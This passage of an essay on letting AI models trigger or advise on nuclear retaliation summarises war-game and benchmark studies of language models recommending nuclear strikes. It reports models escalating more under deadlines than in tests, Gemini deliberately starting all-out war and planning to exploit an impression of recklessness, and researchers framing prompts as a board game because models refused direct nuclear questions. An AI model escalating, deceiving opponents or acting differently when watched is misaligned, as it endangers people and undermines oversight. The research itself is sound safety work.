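GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may therefore act differently when time is short, which weakens the case for giving AI the decisions that people have too little time to make.

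Payne's games also included accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew about the accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war, whereas Gemini started one deliberately.

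The opponents could not tell these accidents from deliberate attacks, and some models used their own accidents to seem more dangerous. After one accident, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless. An AI interpreter would face the same difficulty with a rogue general, because it could understand a rule's purpose without knowing who gave an order.

### Whether the answers stay the same

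A trigger should give the same result whenever the facts are the same. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested AI models for this consistency using 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising to produce 9,514 questions, then asked eight models each question five times, with the possible answers in random order.

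In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. All five answers to a question agreed only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The scenarios are deliberately ambiguous and have no correct answers, so disagreement is not the same as error. Models might agree more often about a clear attack. A designer could also ask the system several times and send any split result to a person, but on questions like these, a person would have to decide more than half the cases. A unanimous result could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake all five times.

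Even the language a model reasons in can change what it recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In a version where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. When Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in, the rate was 93 percent for English and 37 percent for Japanese.

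Five of the nine models recommended launching most of the time in every language. However, the task was framed as a board game that the model's leaders expected it to win, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real strike, but they do show that a change unrelated to the facts can reverse a recommendation.

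Companies have since released stronger models, which may be more consistent. The models in these experiments had to decide what a country should do, and judging whether an event falls within a rule's purpose may be easier. For now, the experiments give designers no good reason to let a language model trigger an irreversible penalty. Letting a model argue for a veto is safer, because its mistakes would let some offenders escape, and catastrophic penalties can deter even if many offenders escape.

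### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues reported in August 2026 that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons. In May 2025, Schwartz and Horowitz named only China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The longer list may reflect new statements or a looser definition of what counts as a statement.

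These promises rule out a machine like Kahn's, at least on paper, but they are much less clear about a machine that advises. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. Arguably, an officer who has one minute to approve an AI's recommendation, and sees only the evidence the AI has selected, is in control of the decision, as was the duty officer in Perimeter's bunker. A stricter promise would also guarantee the person deciding time to think and a source of information independent of the machine, though other countries would find it very hard to check whether a government was keeping it.
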